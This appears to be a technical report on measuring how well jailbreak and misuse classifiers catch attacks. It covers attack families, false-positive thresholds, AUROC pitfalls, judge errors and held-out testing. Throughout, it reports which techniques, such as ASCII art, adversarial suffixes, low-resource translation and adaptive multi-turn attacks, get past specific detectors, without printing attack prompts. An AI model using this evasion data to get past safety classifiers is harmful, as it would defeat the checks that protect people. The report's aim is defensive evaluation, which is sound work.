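Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, investigated whether different techniques also work differently inside a model. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts. (35 times 300 is 10,500, so the total may include the 300 plain requests.) They ran the attempts on five open-weight models and recorded each model's internal state at the end of the prompt. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, on these recordings to predict whether an attempt would succeed.

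Half of the attempts in each dataset were successful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Probes tested on the same methods they had trained on were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. On the omitted method, accuracy averaged less than 70% for most models and often fell below 50%. The probes did consistently better on a Mistral model that had no safety fine-tuning.

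Kirch and colleagues trained probes on nine jailbreak methods and tested them on a tenth. They conclude that success in prediction carries over only within attack families, which suggests that jailbreaks don't all exploit the same weakness and is a good reason to report families separately. However, their probes predict whether an attack will work on a particular model. A misuse classifier has a different task, and it might recognise a harmful request in a disguise that was absent from its training data. Kirch and colleagues also held out only one method at a time, so their results show that methods differ but not which broader grouping is right.

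### Are the boundaries arbitrary?

The main objection to reporting by family is that nothing in a prompt determines where one family ends and another begins. Merging families hides failures, splitting them leaves very few attempts in each, and a developer can choose whichever grouping makes its classifier look best.

Splitting a family can raise the worst-family miss rate or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, because the miss rate for a whole family can't be higher than the rate for its worst part. The worst-family miss rate equals the overall miss rate when all the attacks form one family, and reaches 100% when every prompt is its own family and the classifier misses at least one.

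Waibl and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how much this can matter. Their test used nine groups of prompts, eight with one technique each and one with five psychological techniques together. The groups form three broad families. The family rates below for obfuscation and manipulation are calculated from the published rates for each group.

| Share of attacks missed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
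|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 16% | 18% |
| Obfuscation (six groups) | 20% | about 17% |
| Psychological techniques (one group) | 5% | 28% |
| Manipulation (two groups) | 7% | about 16% |
| **Worst of three families** | **20%** | **28%** |
| **Worst of nine groups (ASCII art)** | **88%** | **60%** |

With three families, GPT-5.2 has the better worst-family figure. With nine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. GPT-5.2 looks better in the coarse grouping because it catches 89% to 97% of the other five kinds of obfuscation, which dilute its failure on ASCII art. Adding more ciphers that it can read would dilute the failure further. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 also flagged more of the harmless prompts in this dataset, 20% against 8%, so neither grouping settles which is the better classifier.)

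Even the nine groups each combine some distinct attacks. Waibl and colleagues put the five psychological techniques in one group because writing a scenario for each prompt was expensive, and their encoding group contains several different codes.

Finer groups can quickly become too small, though. Chu and colleagues have ten questions in each harm domain, so if results were split by both attack and domain, one more miss would change a rate by ten percentage points. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* dropped two harm categories that had 18 and 26 attacks and merged five others into larger ones, with self-harm becoming part of hate speech. In a test with categories merged this way, a classifier could miss every self-harm request and still have a respectable figure for hate speech.

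No single grouping is correct, but testers can make the choice harder to abuse by fixing the taxonomy before testing. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published its taxonomy in February 2026, and Maple and colleagues used it unchanged for the results they released in October. A developer who already knows a classifier's weak spots could still choose a taxonomy in advance that hides them, so it is safer to use one that someone else wrote.

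Testers should also publish their rule for assigning attacks to families, including what happens when an attack fits two. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to one place in the taxonomy according to its dominant mechanism. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses a similar rule for harm domains, putting a request that fits both "Illegal Activities" and a more specific category in the more specific one. MLCommons (2026) argues that without such rules, people labelling the same attacks agree less often and comparisons between organisations become unreliable.

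Showing results at two levels of detail is probably the most useful precaution, since readers can then regroup the attacks themselves. The table above was possible only because Waibl and colleagues published a rate for each group. Maple and colleagues withheld the identity of their attacks, to limit misuse and to stop developers from training on the test, and didn't break down each model's results by attack category. Their twelve attacks covered eight categories, so at least four categories had only one attack. A developer that doesn't name its attacks can still publish the number of techniques and attempts behind each figure.

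When a prompt's family is unclear, someone outside the developer should assign it without knowing whether the classifier caught the prompt. Otherwise the developer could move a few misses into a large family, where they barely affect that family's rate. *The Art of the Jailbreak* uses a vote among several language models to assign prompts to types of cyberattack. This is cheaper than hiring people, but the models may all misclassify a prompt in the same way.

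### Combined and multi-turn attacks

To test combined attacks, Waibl and colleagues used a tool with 148 building blocks, which can form 10,878 pairs. That is too many to treat each pair as a family, so they reported results by the number of blocks instead.

| Median share flagged | One block | Two blocks | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, dedicated detectors | 59% | 64% | 79% |
| Attacks, general models | 85% | 89% | 89% |
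| Harmless requests, dedicated detectors | 52% | 58% | 77% |
| Harmless requests, general models | 3% | 6% | 23% |

The dedicated detectors caught more of the complicated attacks than of the simple ones. But they also flagged more harmless requests when those were written in the complicated formats, so they were probably reacting more to the format than to the harmful content. The attacks used only ten different requests, so the exact percentages may not hold for others.

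It is better to label a combined attack with all its techniques and leave it out of the figures for single techniques. Filing it under its dominant mechanism would keep the number of families manageable, but if role play and encoding each fail alone and work together, the report would attribute the success to only one of them. If a combination gets through much more often than its parts do, it should have its own family in the next test. The tester should then measure it on new prompts, because a combination picked for its high miss rate may have reached that rate partly by chance.

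Multi-turn attacks need different treatment because the number of messages isn't a technique. A role play can take one message or ten. Wang and colleagues put two multi-turn methods in one family. GuardReasoner, a classifier that reasons step by step before deciding, cut the success rate of one method from 23% to 11% when it checked the model's replies. The other method, which adapts to the defence it meets, succeeded 91% of the time without GuardReasoner and 95% with it. A single average for multi-turn attacks would hide this difference.

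Testers can handle this by adding the number of turns to the grid as a third dimension and counting each whole conversation as one attempt. They can then compare the same technique in one message and over several. This makes the grid larger, but leaving out multi-turn attacks can hide the worst failures. Wang and colleagues tested nine guardrails in 13 configurations, and all but one let through at least 91% of attempts with the adaptive method. A single-turn benchmark's worst-family miss rate can't include a failure like that, so developers who use such a benchmark should list multi-turn attacks as an untested family.

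## Measuring each family at a fixed false positive rate

A family's miss rate depends on the classifier's threshold, so rates for different families are comparable only if testers measure them all at the same threshold. Testers should set that threshold using harmless traffic alone, because if they use attack results, their choice of attacks affects the threshold as well as the score.

### Setting the threshold

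The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a false positive budget, α, such as 1% of harmless prompts.
2. Run the classifier on a sample of harmless prompts like those the product receives, and set the threshold so that a share α of them score above it.
3. Freeze the threshold.
4. Run the classifier on a second, separate sample of harmless prompts and record the share it flags.
5. Run the classifier on the attacks and calculate each family's block rate.

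Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, give formulas for the three quantities. In words:

threshold τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in the first harmless sample

realised false positive rate = harmless prompts in the second sample that score above τ / all prompts in that sample

block rate for family A = attacks in A that score above τ / all attacks in A

With 1,000 harmless prompts and a 1% false positive rate, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. Lower rates need larger samples. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues reached on production traffic, even a sample of 10,000 harmless prompts has only five above the threshold.

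Researchers mostly fix the false positive rate at 1% or 5%. For a classifier that refuses requests outright, 5% is a hundred times the production figure of 0.05%. A rate of 5% is more realistic for a classifier that only passes suspicious exchanges to a second one. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' production system, for example, passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

The budget should apply to whatever unit a false alarm interrupts. If a classifier checks every message and independently flags 1% of harmless ones, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-message conversations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets thresholds by the share of whole sessions flagged. Its classifier, built at Reflection AI, is a probe that reads the main model's internal state at every token.

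Some classifiers return only "safe" or "unsafe", which leaves no threshold to adjust. If the classifier is a language model, a tester can often use the probability it gives each answer as a score. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, did this with a general-purpose model that had to answer yes or no. Asking a model for a score from 0 to 100 works less well, because many prompts get the same number and there may be no threshold that gives a false positive rate of exactly 1%.

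If neither is possible, the tester has to report the one operating point available. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks models by average F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were correct. It also gives the share of safe prompts allowed, so readers can see when two models with similar F1 make different errors, but it doesn't break results down by attack family.

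### Checking the realised rate

A 5% budget on one kind of traffic can be a very different rate on another. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, then measured it on three other collections:

| Harmless traffic | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Test sessions from the same sources | 5.44% |
| 3,217 ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| 750 cybersecurity requests | 5.73% |

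In a product used only for ordinary coding, this threshold would produce less than half of the allowed false positives, so the developer could lower it to catch more attacks.

Differences in the realised false positive rate can also make comparisons between classifiers unfair. On a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, the probe caught 78.7%, while three language models used as classifiers caught between 74.8% and 76.7%. All four had the same 5% limit on false positives in the validation data. But the language models flagged only 2.3% to 3.3% of the harmless requests in this test, so the probe's small lead may come entirely from its higher false positive rate.

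The developer has to check the false positive rate again whenever the main model changes, at least for classifiers that read its internal state. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that one model update raised a probe's false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% with the threshold unchanged.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, instead chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error on validation data, counting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe they selected for detecting cyber misuse had a weighted test error of 2.64%. At the same threshold it missed 2.4% of existing jailbreaks, 26.3% of multi-turn attacks and 42.5% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

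This method suits a developer who knows how much each type of error matters, but it puts every classifier at a different false positive rate. On miss rates alone, another of their probes would look better than the selected one. It missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, but it flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

### Why AUROC can be high while a family gets through

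Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A classifier that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates attacks from harmless prompts perfectly has an AUROC of 1.

AUROC compares attacks with all harmless prompts, but the threshold depends only on the few harmless prompts that score highest. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92. At a 5% false positive rate, the threshold lies within that top 8%, so the classifier blocks none of the family.

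If a classifier blocks nothing in a family at a false positive budget of α, then a share α of harmless prompts score at least as high as every attack in the family, so the AUROC can't exceed 1 − α. A family that always gets through can therefore have an AUROC that most readers would call excellent, up to 0.95 at a 5% budget and up to 0.99 at a 1% budget.

Biswas found a similar gap for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to redirect the model that reads it. The yes-or-no model had an AUROC of 0.909 on one type of injection but missed 80.5% of them. Biswas had set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate on standalone prompts. The rate on documents was only 0.1%, so some of the misses came from a threshold that was too strict for documents.

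Partial AUROC is a compromise that covers only the low end of the false positive range. Alfano and colleagues calculated it up to a false positive rate of 10%. On the cybersecurity requests, their probe had the highest full AUROC, at 0.962, but all three language models had a higher partial AUROC. Partial AUROC still averages over false positive rates that few products could accept, and it doesn't give a family's block rate at the threshold in use.

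### Five detectors, four models and twelve families

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts, layer by layer, and looks for unusual patterns.
- GradSafe compares the model's gradients on a prompt with its gradients on safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for hidden states associated with refusal.
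- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on MTK's reference prompts.

The baseline was a perplexity filter, the kind that flags improbable text. The four protected models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B.

Tehabsim and colleagues set a 5% false positive budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, then measured the false positive rate on ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts to a public chatbot. MTK's rate was 11.6% with Llama-3, 27.2% with Mistral, and between the two with the other two models. GradSafe, the probe and the perplexity filter also exceeded 5% on every model.

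The main cause of this seems to be that the Dolly prompts score lower than real ones, which puts the threshold too low. MTK and the probe also had other Dolly prompts among their harmless examples, so Dolly was an especially easy test for them. The small sample doesn't explain the result, because a threshold set on equally few ToxicChat prompts did better.

The wrong threshold also made detection look much better than it was. With the Dolly threshold, MTK blocked an average of 96.5% of attacks across the twelve families on Llama-2 and 93.3% on Llama-3. With a threshold from ToxicChat, the averages fell to 57.0% and 74.2%. The table gives MTK's results at the ToxicChat threshold for five of the families.

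| Share blocked by MTK | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (template with a machine-made suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR (prompts refined by a model) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
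| **Mean of all twelve families** | **57.0%** | **74.2%** | **60.8%** | **55.4%** |
| **Realised false positive rate** | **5.4%** | **3.2%** | **4.8%** | **4.2%** |

On Llama-3, MTK has its best average and also its worst single result, blocking one SAA prompt in 500. Its AUROC for that family is 0.918.

The 500 SAA prompts all carried the same harmful request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built another 850 with different requests. On Llama-3, MTK blocked 0.7% of these, but it blocked 96.9% when they removed the suffix and kept everything else, so the suffix was what got the prompts past MTK. On Vicuna, MTK missed most of the prompts with or without the suffix.

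Some of these results depend heavily on the exact threshold. On Llama-2, MTK's block rate for SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the realised false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Testers should also publish the block rate at a few neighbouring thresholds, so that readers can tell a near miss from a complete failure.

AUROC is still useful for diagnosing the cause of a low block rate. HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA on Llama-3 was 0.09, so it nearly always scored the attacks below harmless prompts. Lowering the threshold can't fix that at any tolerable false positive rate. On Llama-2, MTK separated SAA from harmless prompts well, and allowing a slightly higher false positive rate would have been enough to raise its block rate.

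At a 1% false positive rate, none of the four internal detectors blocked more than 41.6% of attacks on average, on any model. On Llama-2, the perplexity filter blocked 17.1% despite a mean AUROC of only 0.574, while MTK blocked 12.5% with a mean AUROC of 0.935. The filter did better partly because it caught every SAA prompt, while MTK caught none.

Tehabsim and colleagues then tested how MTK's results depend on its reference prompts. They replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which were in the test, and reset the threshold to keep the 5% false positive rate. These figures are averages over three sets of reference prompts, so the starting values differ from those in the previous table.

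| | SAA blocked, before → after | Other eleven families, mean, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |

Replacing the same number of examples with ordinary malicious prompts left the SAA block rate almost unchanged on Llama-3 and Vicuna. On three models, adding examples of a family fixed detection of that family but somewhat weakened detection of the others. On Mistral, it weakened detection of every family. A developer who checked only SAA after the change would have seen a complete success on Llama-3 and missed the losses elsewhere.

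Across 50 random seeds, MTK's block rate for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, while its average AUROC stayed fairly stable. The median block rate was 30.3%, and the 100% in the first table comes from the seed that MTK's creators released. A single run of such a detector is weak evidence of how well it blocks a family, so testers should report several.

These results have clear limits. The four models are old and small, and MTK's behaviour on them is probably weak evidence of how a classifier that a large developer has trained on far more data would behave. Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect for some models. They also used only published attacks and didn't adapt them to the detectors, so the block rates are probably overestimates.

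The mean across families also depends on how the prompts are grouped. Three of the twelve families use the same persuasion technique, with prompts from three different language models. That technique therefore gets a quarter of the weight in the mean, even though the three families have only 19, 37 and 44 prompts.

### What counts as an attack

A family's block rate is the share of its attacks that the classifier blocks, so testers need a rule for which prompts count as attacks. Some prompts in attack datasets don't ask for anything prohibited, and a classifier that correctly lets one through is scored as missing an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that Chu and colleagues had filed under political activities, supposedly in violation of OpenAI's policy. They judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The collection's "harmful" prompts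 also include a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

Rewriting a request can also make it harmless. Kramár and colleagues had a language model turn cyberattack requests into stories, so they used an automated judge to check that the main model's replies to these prompts were harmful.

It is harder to say whether a prompt is an attack when it asks for something prohibited but fails to jailbreak the model. Biswas ran 210 injections against two small models with no other defence, and only about two in five worked. The rest are arguably still attacks, because whether a prompt works depends on the model, and a later version might answer it. A failed attempt is also evidence about the user, so a developer would want the classifier to catch it.

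The better rule is to count every prompt that seeks prohibited help, whether or not it works, and to give a second block rate for only those that worked on the unprotected model. In Biswas's test the two rates would have been similar, because the injections that the detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. The rates may differ for a family that disguises requests so heavily that the classifier misses them but the model can't understand them either. The first rate would then make the family look more dangerous than it is.

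### When the classifier gives no usable verdict

Language-model classifiers sometimes return text that the tester's software can't interpret. *AdaGuard* (2026) counts such an output as a miss if the prompt violated the policy and as a false positive if it didn't. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) leaves these prompts out of the score, which can raise a classifier's result but never lower it. One NVIDIA guard model gave no usable verdict on 36 of 852 replies in a dataset.

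Suppose a classifier blocks 900 of 1,000 attacks, misses 40 and returns nothing usable for 60. Its miss rate is 4.3% if the tester excludes those 60 and 10% if the tester counts them as misses. The difference could be larger in a single family, for instance if the classifier is especially likely to return unusable output for encoded prompts.

When testing a classifier for a particular product, the tester should score unusable outputs according to how the product handles them. If the product lets the message through, an unusable output is a miss on an attack and is not an error on a harmless prompt. If the product blocks the message, the attack is stopped, but a blocked harmless prompt is a false positive. *AdaGuard*'s rule counts an unusable output as a miss on an attack and a false positive on a harmless prompt. That is a reasonable precaution in a benchmark, where nobody knows how the product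 will handle failures.

Bugs in the tester's own software can also produce a wrong block rate. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a guard that begins its output with two line breaks. The test code looked for the verdict at the first position, so it reported a block rate of zero, although the guard blocked almost everything. A tester can catch this error by checking that the probabilities of the two possible labels add up to nearly one at the position where the code reads the verdict.

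### Separating the classifier from the whole system

If the classifier flags 60 attempts out of 100, the main model refuses another 30 and the last 10 get a harmful answer, the classifier's miss rate is 40% and the system's failure rate is 10%. For each family:

share of attempts that succeed = miss rate × share of missed attempts that the model answers harmfully

The refusals belong in the second factor and should never count as blocks by the classifier. To measure the classifier, the tester has to run it on every attempt, including those that another filter would have stopped first. The system figure, which corresponds to the full-system rate in biometrics, needs a separate run with everything switched on. A developer should publish it alongside the miss rate, since a new main model can change the system figure without changing the miss rate.

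The choice of denominator matters a lot in Alfano and colleagues' results. An automated attacker got harmful results from Reflection AI's model in 8.27% of its attempts. When the researchers replayed those successful attempts through the probe, it failed to flag about 7% of them, or 0.56% of all attempts. The attacker had pursued 88 prohibited behaviours. It succeeded at least once on 77 of them without the probe, and on 16 after excluding the successes that the probe flagged. This count of behaviours is the most relevant figure for a patient attacker. The automated attacker never had to get past the probe, so a real one might do better.

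### Judges whose errors differ by family

A classifier's block rate on prompts requires labels only for the requests. Testing the whole system, or a classifier that reads replies, also requires someone to decide which replies are harmful. Testers usually leave this to an automated judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how its errors affect the result:

measured success rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

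Here s is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two families both truly succeed 10% of the time and the judge recognises 90% of real successes in each. If it wrongly counts 5% of the failures in one family and 30% in the other, the measured rates are 13.5% and 36%. The second family looks almost three times as dangerous only because the judge handles it badly. If the tester knows t and f for each family, solving for s corrects the error:

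s = (measured success rate − f) / (t − f)

Judges do seem to vary this much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels across four models and five attack methods, including plain requests. Accuracy varied with both the attack and the model, and was often close to guessing. In one comparison, the method that appeared most successful turned out to be the least successful once the judge's false positives were corrected for. That method tries many variants of each prompt, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

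However, the human labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already marked harmful. This left out nearly all the easy refusals, so the judges' accuracy in ordinary use should be higher.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found much better agreement. Mu ran six judges on two collections of human-labeled replies, one of 400 and one of 330. The best judge, JADES, agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time on the first collection and 95.2% on the second. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on the first and 3.9% on the second. Its lead on the second collection is more convincing because the same researchers created JADES and the first collection.

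The judge from JailbreakBench matched 85.5% of the labels in the second collection, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were real. Mu's figures imply that it reported about 85 successes when there were 73, because it produced 30 false positives and missed 18 real successes. A total can therefore be roughly right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. If the false positives were concentrated in one family and the missed successes in another, both families' rates would be wrong. Mu set out to compare the judges by attack family but published only totals for each collection, so whether this happened with any of these six judges remains untested.

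The definition of harm can matter more than the choice of judge. Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 replies that the HarmBench judge, one of the better ones in Mu's comparison, had marked as harmful. Only three contained help someone could act on, so they left judge-based results out of their main findings. Testers who need such results should have people label a sample from every family, using a written definition of harm. The sample should include replies the judge marked as harmless, because t can't be estimated without them.

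## Testing on families the classifier has not seen

A classifier may block nearly every attack in a family only because its training data contained many similar attacks. To estimate how well it handles new techniques, a tester can leave one family out of the training data and then test the classifier on that family, as biometric researchers do with types of spoof.

### How to hold a family out

A developer who controls the training data can follow six steps, known as leave-one-family-out testing:

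1. Choose a family and remove all its attacks from the training data, including near-copies filed under another name and combined attacks that use the same technique.
2. Remove them from the tuning data as well, so that they can't influence the choice of settings or which version to keep.
3. Retrain the classifier from the same starting point.
4. Set the threshold on harmless prompts, at the usual false positive budget.
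5. Measure the miss rate on the family left out.
6. Put that family back, take out the next one, and repeat for every family.

A tester who looks at the held-out attacks before setting the threshold will overestimate the classifier's performance, because the best threshold varies widely across datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), it ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the test dataset.

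The tester should also do an ordinary run for comparison, in which the classifier is trained on part of the family and tested on the rest. Suppose it misses 5% of a family in the ordinary run and 40% when the family is held out. The 35-point difference is the effect of not having seen the technique. Without the ordinary run, a 40% miss rate could mean that the family is hard to detect.

With twelve families, this procedure produces twelve classifiers, but the developer will release a different one, trained on all twelve families. The held-out miss rates therefore estimate how well the developer's training method works on a new family, and the released classifier will probably do better on these twelve. Retraining also takes time and compute. Fomin needed only minutes per round with a simple probe, but warns that the procedure could be impractical for a classifier that takes long to train.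 A developer who can't run every round could hold out the three or four families that differ most from the rest.

### Near-copies and other leaks

Removing a family by its label is rarely enough, because similar prompts may remain elsewhere in the training data. There are two common ways to check for them.

One check is to search for long runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) did this for an AI agent guardrail, using runs of one to thirteen words. Short runs always overlap, since they are mostly common phrases, but at ten words the overlap was zero.

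The other check converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the training prompt most similar to each test prompt. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that for at least 99.7% of its test instructions, the most similar training prompt had a similarity below 0.90, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

Neither check is ideal for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak combines a technique with a request. Two prompts made from the same template can look different if one is about malware and the other about poisons, and prompts that use unrelated techniques can look similar if they make the same request. It would probably work better to decode any encoded prompts, remove the request, and compare what is left.

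Translations of training examples are even harder to find. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* presents a small classifier for Russian and English and audits its own test sets. At least 27.1% of the Russian prompt injections overlapped with the training data, and the classifier missed only 4 of those 4,417 attacks. The English test set is a translation of the same attacks and showed little overlap, but the audit only compared texts in the same language, so this doesn't show that the English attacks were new to the classifier.

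*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues more broadly that after a developer deletes every exact copy of a benchmark's items from the training data, paraphrases, discussions of the answers and synthetic data based on the items can still remain. Jailbreak classifiers have this problem too, because most start from a language model trained on large parts of the internet. That data probably includes descriptions of well-known jailbreaks, which the classifier's developer can't remove.

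Using a test set to tune a classifier also leaks information about that set. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro team used three of its internal test sets to decide which changes to keep, and didn't record how often it consulted each one. It held back a fourth set, of 156 Russian dialogues, and used it only once, after the model was final. On that set the classifier flagged 56% of the safe replies, compared with 4% and 19% on two of the sets used in development. The replies in the fourth set were unusual because they stayed in character after a jailbreak attempt, so tuning may explain only part of the difference. But the team would have missed the high rate of false alarms if it had tested only on the sets it used for tuning.

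### Four ways to split the data

Many papers hold out a random sample of their prompts, a whole dataset, or a whole category of attack, rather than an attack family.

| What the tester holds out | What the classifier may already have seen |
|---|---|
| Random prompts | The same techniques, from the same datasets |
| One dataset | The same techniques, from other datasets |
| One family | The same datasets, with other techniques |
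| One category | Attacks from other categories only |

Fomin compared three of these, omitting only the one that holds out a family. The test used 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. The harmless prompts were mostly emails and ordinary instructions. The main classifier was a linear probe on the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B.

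The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when Fomin used five-fold cross-validation, which randomly divides the prompts into fifths and tests on each fifth after training on the other four. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. The official test sets that came with six of the datasets didn't reveal this drop. The AUROC on them was 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts.

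The loss varied widely between datasets. For the six with official test sets, accuracy fell by between 1 and 25 points when the dataset was left out of training. The loss also depended on the base model. AUROC fell by 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B and by 15.4 and 16.5 points on two small Qwen models. Probes on Llama detected 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while probes on the smallest Qwen model detected none. All four models had scored almost perfectly under cross-validation.

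An AUROC of 0.912 also doesn't show how poor detection was at low false positive rates. With datasets held out, the Llama probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks when the threshold was set to flag 3.0% of harmless prompts, and 20.4% when it was set to flag 0.4%.

Fomin then held out whole categories:

| Share classified correctly | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
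| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The fall for harmful requests is large because that category consists of two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts have similar internal representations. When Fomin held out only one, the other stayed in training and partly substituted for it. The same can happen with attack families, so holding out one cipher while training on five others is a much easier test than a new technique would be.

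Holding out more data can improve the result. Detection of one set of email injections rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also held out the other two injection datasets, possibly because the probe had learned misleading patterns from them.

Results within a category also varied more than results between categories. With one dataset held out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, though both contain harmful requests. This suggests that layout and style, as well as technique, affect detection. If each family comes from its own dataset, a high miss rate in a leave-one-family-out test could be due to an unfamiliar technique or an unfamiliar format.

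The reverse problem, holding out types of attack but training and testing within the same datasets, is just as common. Fomin points it out in TaskTracker, an earlier detector of prompt injections. The strictest test would hold out both, by removing a family from every training dataset and testing on examples of it from a dataset not used in training.

### Why a classifier learns the dataset

Of the 17 datasets in Fomin's leave-one-out test (two password datasets counted as one), six contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts. In such a collection, a classifier can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. If every prompt that looks like an office email is harmless, the classifier can learn to recognise email formatting rather than attacks. This shortcut works in cross-validation, where every dataset appears in both training and testing, but fails on a new source.

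The information needed for this shortcut was certainly available. Fomin trained another classifier to guess which dataset a prompt belonged to, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for random guessing.

To find out how much the attack classifier used such information, Fomin broke the model's internal state down into features that ideally each represent one concept. For each feature, Fomin compared its weight in the full classifier with its weight after removing each dataset in turn:

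retention = the lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with all datasets)

A retention near 1 means the feature is equally useful whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 22 were on Gemma. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give from 7 to 28 shortcuts on Llama.

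Fomin explicitly doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Removing all 14 from the Llama classifier changed its average AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried much the same information. The gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts, so it isn't limited to datasets with only one kind of prompt.

Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data:

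| Fix | Change in the held-out result, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier for using signals that identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the internal state that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder correction | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
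| Switch off the shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to closing a gap of 8 points or more. Removing the 16 directions improved detection on one injection dataset by 21.4 points but worsened it on another by 34.4, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The signals that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing one damages the other. Fomin describes the evidence as consistent with this explanation but not proof of it.

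The four balancing fixes probably failed because they change how much each known dataset counts but can't supply examples of attacks that none of the datasets contain. Fomin didn't search all possible settings, so one of the seven fixes might still work with different ones. A linear probe is also a very simple classifier, and a larger classifier trained on more varied data may depend less on formatting.

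### When the training data are secret

Customers, regulators and most academics can't hold out a family, because they can't retrain a vendor's classifier and often don't know what its training data contained. This affects published comparisons too. Fomin could leave out each dataset in turn and retrain the probe, but had to use Meta's Prompt Guard 2 as released. At a 0.4% false positive rate, Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and the probe caught 20.4%. Some of that lead could come from Prompt Guard 2 having trained on prompts similar or even identical to the test prompts.

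An outsider can instead use attacks that appeared after the developer finished the classifier. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) starts from a guardrail that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026, and takes its new threats from traffic between April and June. Three were techniques, such as rewriting a request in classical Chinese, and three were harmful subjects that the guardrail had not covered, such as help with gambling.

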